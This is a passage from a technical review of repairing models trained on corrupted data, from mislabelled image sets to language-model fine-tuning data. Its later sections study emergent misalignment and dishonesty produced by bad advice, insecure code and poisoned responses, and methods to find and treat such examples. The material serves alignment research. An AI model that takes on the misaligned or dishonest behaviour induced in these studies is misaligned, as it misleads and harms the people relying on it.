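The study also includes a case where removal appears to be harmful. de Santana and Cordeiro added pictures from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels, so a photograph of a lamp might be labelled "dog". With 60% such pictures, the base model reached 95.11%, but retraining without them gave only 90.98%. They argue that these images still helped the network learn general visual features and removing them made the training set too small. If so, a detector with perfect precision would have flagged only examples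 worth keeping.

Two details make me-too conclusions from this result unsafe.

 

The base model's accuracy is 95.11% with both 30% and 60% of these pictures, although the second mixture should contain far fewer real CIFAR-10 images. When half of the 60% were instead CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels, retraining reached only 75.64%. Removing everything corrupted should leave 20,000 correctly labelled images in both 60% cases, so the two retrained networks should be about equally accurate, but they differ by 15 percentage points. The explanation may still be right, but testing it requires training the base model and the retrained network on the same real images.

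### Full repairs and human label errors

In a full repair, each method also has to find the harmful examples itself. The most informative test is on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, because people made the labeling errors. Huang and colleagues report that removal with EWC-influence and EWC-deletion lowered the base model's accuracy from 77.76% to 71.80%, while BIR raised it to 85.50%.

This is BIR's best evidence, since a gain that large on human errors is unlikely to be chance. It is weaker evidence against removal in general. About 40% of the labels are wrong, so flagging the true number of errors means erasing about 18,000 of 45,000 examples by raising the loss on them, which can easily damage a network. Li and colleagues removed flagged examples from the same kind of data and retrained, and accuracy rose by 11.6 points for one network and 17.0 for the other. Their networks were pretrained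 on ImageNet and they were able to do a full training run, so the gains aren't directly comparable with BIR's. But they show that removal can work on these labels if detection is good and the network is retrained on the remaining data.

BIR can also leave a network less accurate than the base model, as it did with LeNet, a small early image network, on MNIST with damaged pixels. There may have been little to repair, since noisy images did little harm in Tanno and colleagues' tests. BIR also replaced correct labels with predictions. An owner should therefore keep the base model if no repair does better on trusted validation images.

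### Further training on clean data alone

The simplest alternative skips detection and trains the base model further on clean data. Gou, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) on language models that answer questions about images. They trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that connects an image network to a language model, on 100,000 examples of instructions and responses. For up to 60% of the examples, they had GPT-4o replace the correct response with a plausible wrong one, such as two giraffes instead of three. They measured performance by the average score on 11 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

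The researchers then continued training on correct examples with the same settings as before, without identifying the harmful examples or undoing their influence. With 20,000 correct examples, models improved at every level of corruption, and with more they quickly approached the performance of a model trained only on clean data.

The clean data can come from the corrupted dataset itself. Gou and colleagues also asked the corrupted model whether each training response was correct, then continued training it on the responses it was most confident were correct. At 50% corruption, this raised the average score from 49.13 to 60.17, compared with 61.65 for a model trained on entirely clean data, recovering about 88% of the score lost to corruption. Continuing to train the corrupted model on the selected examples also worked better than training a new model on them from scratch, so the corrupted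 model had evidently learned something useful.

The selected examples must be mostly correct. Choosing those with the lowest loss raised the score only to 54.69, and two other selection rules lowered it slightly. For the smallest language model, with half a billion parameters, only examples known to be correct restored performance.

Gou and colleagues' results also give a rough limit on how much correcting corrupted examples could improve on removing them. A model trained on 40,000 clean examples scored 59.3, and one trained on 100,000 scored 61.7. At 60% corruption, perfect removal would leave 40,000 clean examples, so perfectly correcting the other 60,000 could add only about 2.4 points. A model trained with those 60,000 left uncorrected scored 39.1.

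They also tried one form of removal, switching off parameters that matter to corrupted examples but not to clean ones. Disabling 1.39% of the parameters raised the score from 39.1 to 57.1. However, they used a model trained only on clean data to choose which parameters to spare, and an owner with such a model does not need a repair.

BIR must therefore be compared with further training on clean data, but these results don't show how well that training would do on BIR's tasks. Twenty thousand examples are a fifth of the training data in those experiments, while BIR's clean set for CIFAR-10 is 2.2% of the training data. The language model also had extensive knowledge from earlier training, and the wrong responses may mainly have taught it to answer incorrectly. A classifier trained from scratch on swapped labels has no such knowledge to recover. With only 1,000 clean photographs, it could also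 overfit before it unlearned its mistakes.

### Loss correction and reweighting with trusted data

Other methods use a small trusted set during training and never divide the data into flagged and unflagged examples. Hendrycks and co-authors proposed one in 2018, called Gold Loss Correction. It first trains a network on the noisy labels and applies it to the trusted images of each class. The average predictions give an estimate of the noise transition matrix T(k, m) from the previous section. A new network then trains on the trusted examples as usual, and on each other example with the loss

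−log Σ_k p(k | x) T(k, m)

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the image would have its given label after the usual labelling errors.

In the digit example, about 40% of 1s and about 60% of 7s are labelled "7". Suppose that, for a picture of a 1, the new network assigns a probability of 0.94 to "1", 0.05 to "7" and 0.01 to a third digit that is never labelled "7". If the picture is labelled "7", ordinary cross-entropy pushes the network away from "1" with a strength of 0.94. The corrected loss gives that label a probability of 0.94 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.41, and the push away from "1" shrinks to about 0.014. The network can keep its correct prediction because the matrix already accounts for the labelling error.

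This method avoids the harm of wrong flags because it doesn't flag examples. But it needs a new training run, and its matrix still ignores differences between pictures of the same class. With 30 clean images per digit, the matrix entries would also be rough estimates.

Another approach gives every training example a weight. Ren and co-authors (2018) choose the weights using a small trusted set, and Meta-Weight-Net (2019) learns a function that computes them. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that both typically do better than fixed weighting rules when labels are noisy. In Ren and co-authors' method, each example's weight depends on whether its gradient agrees with the gradient on the trusted data. The loss-change score is based on the same comparison, but this method repeats it throughout training, so an example that loses its weight early can regain it later, unlike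 a removed example.

Recent successors mostly learn how to correct the training signal:

- *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) learns a vector for each example that rescales the network's raw class scores, so that a wrong label can still produce a useful update.
- *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) trains a classifier and a label-correcting function together, and uses the clean labels to keep the two from drifting into shared mistakes. It reports better accuracy than leading meta-learning methods with less computation.
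- *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (2026) addresses the cost of such methods, which have to tune the corrections while the classifier that depends on them is still learning.

These methods have the same access to trusted labels as BIR, so they are more natural competitors to it than pure removal is. But they usually train a new network, so they would not suit an owner who wants to keep the existing one.

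### Choosing a treatment

The table is a guide to what to try first. Its cut-offs are rough judgements, since no experiment has varied all four conditions together. The hand checks described earlier give the precision and show how many benign examples would remain in each class and known rare group. If a rare group would lose most of its examples, those examples should go back into the training data before anything is removed, however large the dataset is.

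Two baselines that take little compute are worth running alongside whichever method the table suggests. One fine-tunes the base model on the clean set alone, and the other fine-tunes it on the clean set together with the unflagged data. If a more elaborate repair cannot beat both on trusted validation images, its extra steps are not worth keeping.

| Precision of flagged set | Benign data left per class | Clean set | Training budget | Try first |
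|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Thousands | Enough for validation | Full run | Remove and retrain |
| Above 90% | Thousands | Enough for validation | Short run | Fine-tune on the remaining data |
| 50–90% | Thousands | Enough for validation | Either | Remove, with a looser threshold if many errors remain |
| Above 50% | Hundreds or fewer | At least 30 per class | Short run | BIR, or soft labels on the original images |
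| Below 50% | Any amount | At least 30 per class | Full run | Loss correction or reweighting, with no removal |
| Below 50% | Any amount | At least 30 per class | Short run | Fine-tune on the clean set and stop early |
| Any | Hundreds or fewer | Under 10 per class | Either | Correct flagged labels by hand and add them to the clean set |

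## Applying the procedure to language-model fine-tuning data

Repairing a language model takes the same two steps, finding the training examples responsible for a failure and then treating them. But each example is a piece of text instead of a labelled picture, and failures are harder to define. The evidence on treatment also differs, in that removing flagged text often does little, while rewriting it can change a model's behaviour a lot.

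### Responses instead of labels

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a huge general collection of text, a stage known as pretraining, and then usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with responses. For a pair with instruction x and response y, the loss adds up the cross-entropy of the response's tokens:

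L(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Deleting a flagged response can waste more than deleting a mislabelled picture, because a response can be mostly right. If one sentence in a page of medical advice is wrong, the rest may still be worth learning from. Correcting a response is also harder than correcting a mislabelled digit, which has only nine other possible labels. A person or a program has to write the new response, and an instruction can have countless acceptable ones.

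The failures are behaviours, such as giving dangerous advice or inventing facts. There is rarely a single right answer to compare responses with, so researchers usually have a second language model judge them, and any mistakes that model makes affect the results.

In place of a clean set, the owner collects queries, which are prompts with responses that show the wanted or unwanted behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, measure a behaviour by how probable the model finds such responses. If query j has prompt xⱼ and a response yⱼ of Tⱼ tokens, the measure over M queries is

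f(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Dividing by Tⱼ stops long responses from dominating. An influence function then estimates each training example's effect on f. When the queries show a wanted behaviour, a positive value means the example is helpful, which is the reverse of the sign convention used earlier for losses.

A query set covers only one behaviour, so it is more like Tanno and colleagues' set of failures than BIR's clean set. General ability therefore needs a separate test after the repair.

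### Emergent misalignment

Most recent work on finding harmful fine-tuning data uses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data from a narrow domain behaves badly in general. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trace the term to a 2025 paper by Betley and co-authors. Later studies produced the effect in several model families with insecure code and bad medical advice. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone does not cause it.

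One proposed explanation is that the model already learned to represent a harmful character during its earlier training. Fine-tuning can then easily fit the bad data by strengthening that character, which also appears in conversations about other topics.

This is a useful test of repair because the researchers know which examples are bad, as they do with planted label errors. It is also difficult because the failures occur on questions that have little in common with the training data, so searching for training examples that resemble the failures may find nothing useful.

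### Some bad advice does more harm than the rest

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, mostly about other subjects, ten times each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, while the scoring model rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned.

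They ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on these answers, removed a fifth of the data and trained again. Each removal result comes from 12 training runs, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. As a baseline, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a prompt or response is.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
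|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

The scores are informative, since removing the top and bottom of the ranking gave results about 15 points apart. But removing the 1,180 worst examples was a poor repair, because the resulting model still misbehaved in 40% of its answers. The remaining 4,720 examples were all bad advice too, and a random 5% of the data (295 examples) was enough to produce at least as much misalignment as the whole dataset. Retraining failed in the same way on Goel and colleagues' image backdoors when too many poisoned images remained.

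Paulo and colleagues tested the more realistic case in which only part of the data is bad, using equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. Yet removing the fifth of the data with the highest influence led to slightly less misalignment than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful. Some bad examples contribute much more to misalignment than others, so a method that is worse at identifying bad examples can still be better at choosing which to remove.

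That small advantage may not justify the extra work. With either method, training only on the fifth of the mixture it rated safest produced no misalignment. If a classifier can recognise the bad examples and plenty of good ones remain, using the classifier is simpler. Influence functions are more useful when nobody knows in advance what the bad examples look like.

The most influential responses were often overconfident and plainly wrong. One told a digital strategist with a year's experience to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential responses recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. But a language model's ratings of the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities predicted the results of retraining less well than influence did.

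The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Using another model's ranking to choose which examples to remove usually had less effect than using the model's own. A published list of harmful examples would therefore be only a rough guide for repairing a different model.

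### Describing the unwanted behaviour

The scores also depend on how the queries represent the behaviour. Suppose a query asks about revenge, and the model's violent answer also mentions privacy rules and identity checks. A training example about tax law could then score highly because it makes the words about rules more likely.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which ordinary influence functions returned training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Its method uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It needs a direction v in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Instead of estimating each training example's influence on the probability of particular words, the method estimates its influence on the strength of the trait, v · a(x), where a(x) is the activations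 on a query x.

They also derive two scores that take less compute by leaving out parts of the calculation. Here y is the response in the training data and y′ is the one the model would have generated.

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

Projection difference measures how much more of the trait the training response shows than the model's own response does. The vector filter scores only the training response, so the model doesn't have to generate one. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions. At these rates, 100,000 examples would take the vector filter about an hour and a half and Concept Influence more than 32 hours. These times leave out estimating the inverse Hessian, which Concept Influence and ordinary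 influence functions also require.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets. Half of each was misaligned, consisting of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths solutions with mistakes. Concept Influence gave the best results throughout. The scores that take little compute worked well on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths. A maths solution with a mistake does not sound evil, so its activations probably contain little of the trait, even though training on many such solutions can produce it.

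Another experiment used a real dataset, OASST1, which contains more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, about 2 to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of these conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8.

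This supports removal when benign data is plentiful, since discarding 95% of the conversations, nearly all of them harmless, had no measurable downside. The improvement in safety is harder to interpret because the evil score rose with the amount of training data in general, so some of the improvement probably comes from training on less data. Kowal and colleagues also chose this result as the best of all the settings they tried, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

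Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, keep to probabilities but compare two responses to each query. They collect questions on which fine-tuning made the model's answer worse, and pair the bad answer with the one the model gave before. What the two answers have in common, such as the subject, then largely cancels out. They also give each pair a weight

w = p(bad) / (p(bad) + p(good))

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If this mean is 0.4 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, the weight is 0.8. With the two values reversed, it is 0.2. PRISM therefore concentrates on the failures the model is most inclined towards. Dropping the weights made the ranking worse in all eight tests with the largest model, but they have an obvious disadvantage, since a rare and serious failure could count for very little.

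Lin and colleagues tested PRISM on three models, using data mixtures in which 1, 10, 20 or 50% of the examples were harmful. They removed the same share of the data with each method, retrained the model and measured how often it was dishonest on MASK, an honesty benchmark. The table averages their results over five combinations of model and type of harmful data.

| Harmful share | No removal | Random removal | PRISM |
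|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 51.5% |
| 20% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 53.9% |
| 50% | 63.9% | 63.0% | 59.7% |

Each of the 20 underlying figures for a method comes from a single run. Their spacing implies that the test had only about 274 questions, which gives each figure a standard error of about 3 points. Still, PRISM beat random removal in 19 of the 20 cases and tied in the other, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

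It is less clear that PRISM works by removing the harmful examples. It improves on no removal by 3.4 to 4.8 points at every harmful share, although the mixtures at the bottom of the table contain 50 times as many harmful examples as those at the top. With 1% harmful data, the filtered models were dishonest 47.2% of the time, while models trained on correct data alone averaged 49.3%. Removing every planted example would leave only correct data, so it could hardly explain the lower rate. Some correct examples may also make the models less honest on this test, and PRISM may be finding those. The queries come from the same benchmark as the test, so some of the gain may be specific to its questions.

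AUC was again a poor predictor of how well the repair worked. Lin and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each training example was harmful. Its average AUC was 0.63, close to PRISM's 0.66, but removing the examples it flagged left an average dishonesty rate of 57.0%, almost the same as the 57.2% when nothing was removed. With PRISM, the average was 53.1%.

### Whether highly ranked examples have the property sought

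These tests measure how a model changes after removal, but an example can be influential without showing the behaviour itself. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) test influence scores more directly. They choose a property that can be filtered out of the training text, then train one model on all the text and another on the filtered text. If only the first model learns the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good influence score should rank them highly.

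The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as the use of reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. To focus the scores on the property, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct one. Words that the two versions share then have little effect on the result.

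They found that the highly ranked examples are relevant on average, but do not always have the property. How many have it, and how the others are relevant, depends on the property, the model size and the method. Earlier work they cite found a similar problem with facts in much larger models, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

This makes flagged text difficult to check by reading. With mislabelled digits, a person can count the errors in a sample of the flagged images. A flagged text that looks innocent may be a false alarm, or it may contribute to the behaviour in a way the reader cannot see, and the only way to find out which is to retrain the model. However, the models in this evaluation were small, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text, and the experiments concern pretraining. Fine-tuning data is much smaller and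 more uniform, so the scores may be more reliable there.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues compared different treatments of the same chosen examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false assumption. They described this behaviour with 300 such questions and short replies that decline to answer.

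They trained four models, with between one and seven billion parameters, on 64,000 examples from a public fine-tuning collection. For each model, they ranked the examples by influence on abstention and took the 1,600 at each end (2.5% of the data per set), calling these sets "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful". One supposedly harmful example contains a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and a response that confidently compares them.

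They then trained each model again from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after changing one of the sets in one of these ways:

- deleting the examples
- giving them double weight in the loss
- replacing their responses with one of 80 ways of declining to answer
- replacing their responses with one of 20 statements of willingness to comply

Deleting examples based on their influence scores did not reliably change how often the models abstained in the way the theory predicts. Deleting the supposedly harmful examples should have made the models abstain more, and deleting the helpful ones should have made them abstain less. The effects were small, changed during training and were sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Doubling the weights worked no better, nor did taking twice as many examples, which in several cases moved the behaviour further in the wrong direction.

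Rewriting responses so that they decline to answer had a much larger effect. The table shows the resulting recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
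| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

For three of the models, rewriting the supposedly harmful examples raised recall by 10 to 16 points more than rewriting random ones. These gains tended to grow during training, whereas rewriting the helpful examples often had a large early effect that faded. Rewriting more examples had a larger effect. Statements of willingness to comply lowered recall.

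Gemma is the exception, because rewriting its harmful examples raised recall by only 1.9 points more than random rewriting, while rewriting its helpful ones raised it by 15.3 points more. The examples at the harmful end of Gemma's ranking overlap by 12 to 15% with those at the helpful end of the other models' rankings, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that this overlap may partly explain the difference. An owner who knows only the scores could not tell in advance which end of the ranking to rewrite.

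The scores therefore seem better at finding examples that matter for a behaviour than at telling whether they help or harm it. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, according to a separate measure taken from the models' activations. Paulo and colleagues found that removing examples consistently changed the behaviour in the predicted direction, but they removed 20% of a dataset in which every example encouraged it. Removing 2.5% of a varied collection leaves many other examples that teach nearly the same thing.

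Influence estimates also predict a larger benefit from rewriting a harmful response than from deleting it, just as they do for relabelling a mislabelled image rather than removing it. Suppose an old response has an influence of −1 on abstention and its replacement has an influence of +4. To first order, deleting the old response improves abstention by 1, while rewriting it improves abstention by 5. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, the scores of the examples identified as harmful changed from negative to positive and rose more than those of any other group.

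### Side effects of rewriting

Recall improved, but overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction for all four models. In the largest model, rewriting the harmful examples raised recall from 46.9% to 63.3% but lowered precision, here the share of abstentions that were appropriate, from 77.0% to 67.7%. The model declined more of the questions it should decline but also more of those it should answer, and its overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 70.0%. Whether the rewriting is an improvement depends on how much worse a made-up answer is than an unnecessary refusal.

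The change was fairly specific. Recall rose most on the two kinds of unanswerable question in the query set, and much less on subjective questions and questions that leave out necessary context.

Luo and colleagues measured general ability only for the smallest model. Its score on school maths problems fell from 38.7% to 36.2% when they replaced the responses in either the helpful or the harmful examples with refusals. It fell to 35.5% when they did this to random examples instead, so replacing responses seems to lower the maths score whichever examples are chosen. Scores on three tests of common sense and science changed by about one point or less.

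The side effects were worse when Luo and colleagues used the method to make models refuse dangerous requests. In the largest model, rewriting the helpful examples raised the score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while deleting the same examples left it at 0.78. But the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. They conclude that the method needs refinement before it suits this purpose.

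### How far rewriting supports correction

These results favour changing flagged examples over removing them, but they are weaker evidence for BIR's claim that a flagged example contains something worth keeping. Rewriting keeps the instruction and discards the whole response. Any accurate facts in the response about the two pieces of music are lost, and the model learns to decline instead. The researchers wrote this new supervision, much as a person would assign a new label.

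Replacing the responses to randomly chosen instructions with refusals adds the same number of refusals but has much less effect, so the number of refusals alone doesn't explain the result. But most of those instructions are probably answerable, which makes a refusal a bad response to them. A more demanding control would add 1,600 new unanswerable questions with suitable replies and leave the original data unchanged. If that worked as well, finding the influential examples would be unnecessary.

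The experiments differ from a repair in other ways. Nobody had corrupted the fine-tuning data, and examples were called "harmful" only because of their scores. Luo and colleagues retrained each model from its starting point instead of repairing the finished one. A stock refusal is a suitable replacement only when the model should refuse, so someone would have to write good medical advice to replace bad medical advice.

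Lin and colleagues' results suggest how much correcting wrong answers, instead of removing them, might achieve. Before testing PRISM, they fine-tuned each model on entirely wrong data and, separately, on entirely correct data. Llama 3.1 8B was dishonest 53.3% of the time before fine-tuning, 74.5% after training on wrong medical answers and 47.5% after training on correct ones. If all the training data is wrong, removing it leaves nothing to train on, so dishonesty can at best return to 53.3%. Correcting every answer could lower it to 47.5%. Training on correct data lowered dishonesty below its original level in all nine combinations of model and subject, by between 4 and 23 points.

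That advantage should shrink when much of the data is already correct, because the model can learn the same things from the correct part. It is also an upper limit, since it assumes every correction is right. Still, it suggests that correcting text, like correcting images, is worthwhile when removing the bad examples would leave too little good data on the subject.

### Limiting what a model learns from flawed text

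Another option is to keep the flawed responses in the data but change what the model learns from them. The best-known method of this kind is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the flaw to each training prompt. According to Paulo and colleagues, the first work on emergent misalignment found that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explained that the insecure code was for educational purposes. Two later papers on inoculation prompting reinforced that finding.

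The gradient suggests why this could work. As with image labels, the push towards a token is one minus its probability. Suppose a piece of bad advice begins with a token that has a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary question and 0.6 after an instruction to give bad advice. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.9 to 0.4. The model also links what it learns to the instruction, which will be absent in normal use.

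This method is attractive for repair because wrong flags may do little damage. If the owner adds the instruction to a good response by mistake, the model still trains on that response, whereas removal would lose it. The owner needs to know what kind of flaw to describe and has to fine-tune the model again from its earlier state, so the method suits someone who still has that version of the model and the data.

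*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) proposes preventative steering, which applies a similar idea to the activations. During training, the direction for the unwanted trait is added to the model's activations, which reduces how much the model must learn the trait to fit the data. After training, the owner stops adding the direction.

Paulo and colleagues also mention several methods that change the training procedure:

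- A penalty on how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones can let the model learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned.
- Concept ablation removes chosen directions from the activations during training. Models still learn the narrow task but show less misaligned behaviour.
- Mixing in safe examples, selected automatically, counteracts the bad ones. This resembles further training on clean data, which worked well for Gou and colleagues' models.

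Kaczér and co-authors (2026) compared several defences that work during training, including the penalty and the safe examples. Paulo and colleagues report that none of them fully prevented emergent misalignment while preserving what the model learned from the narrow data. That data was itself bad, so preserving what the model learned from it was only a test. In a repair, the owner would want to keep the useful part of a response, such as the working parts of code that has a security hole.

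Token-level loss masking most closely matches the aim of keeping what is useful in a harmful example. The loss on a response is a sum over its tokens, so the owner can leave out the wrong tokens and train on the rest. Paulo and colleagues already exclude the user's half of each conversation from the loss in this way. If a 300-token answer contains one false sentence of 20 tokens, masking that sentence instead of deleting the whole answer would keep 93% of its tokens for training.

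However, the false sentence would still be part of the context for everything after it, so the model would learn to continue from it as if it were true. The owner also has to locate the error within the response, which is harder than flagging the whole response. The influence scores in this section are for whole examples. An influence function can in principle score single tokens, because the gradient of the loss is a sum over tokens, but Sindlinger and colleagues' results are a reason to check token scores by hand before relying on them.
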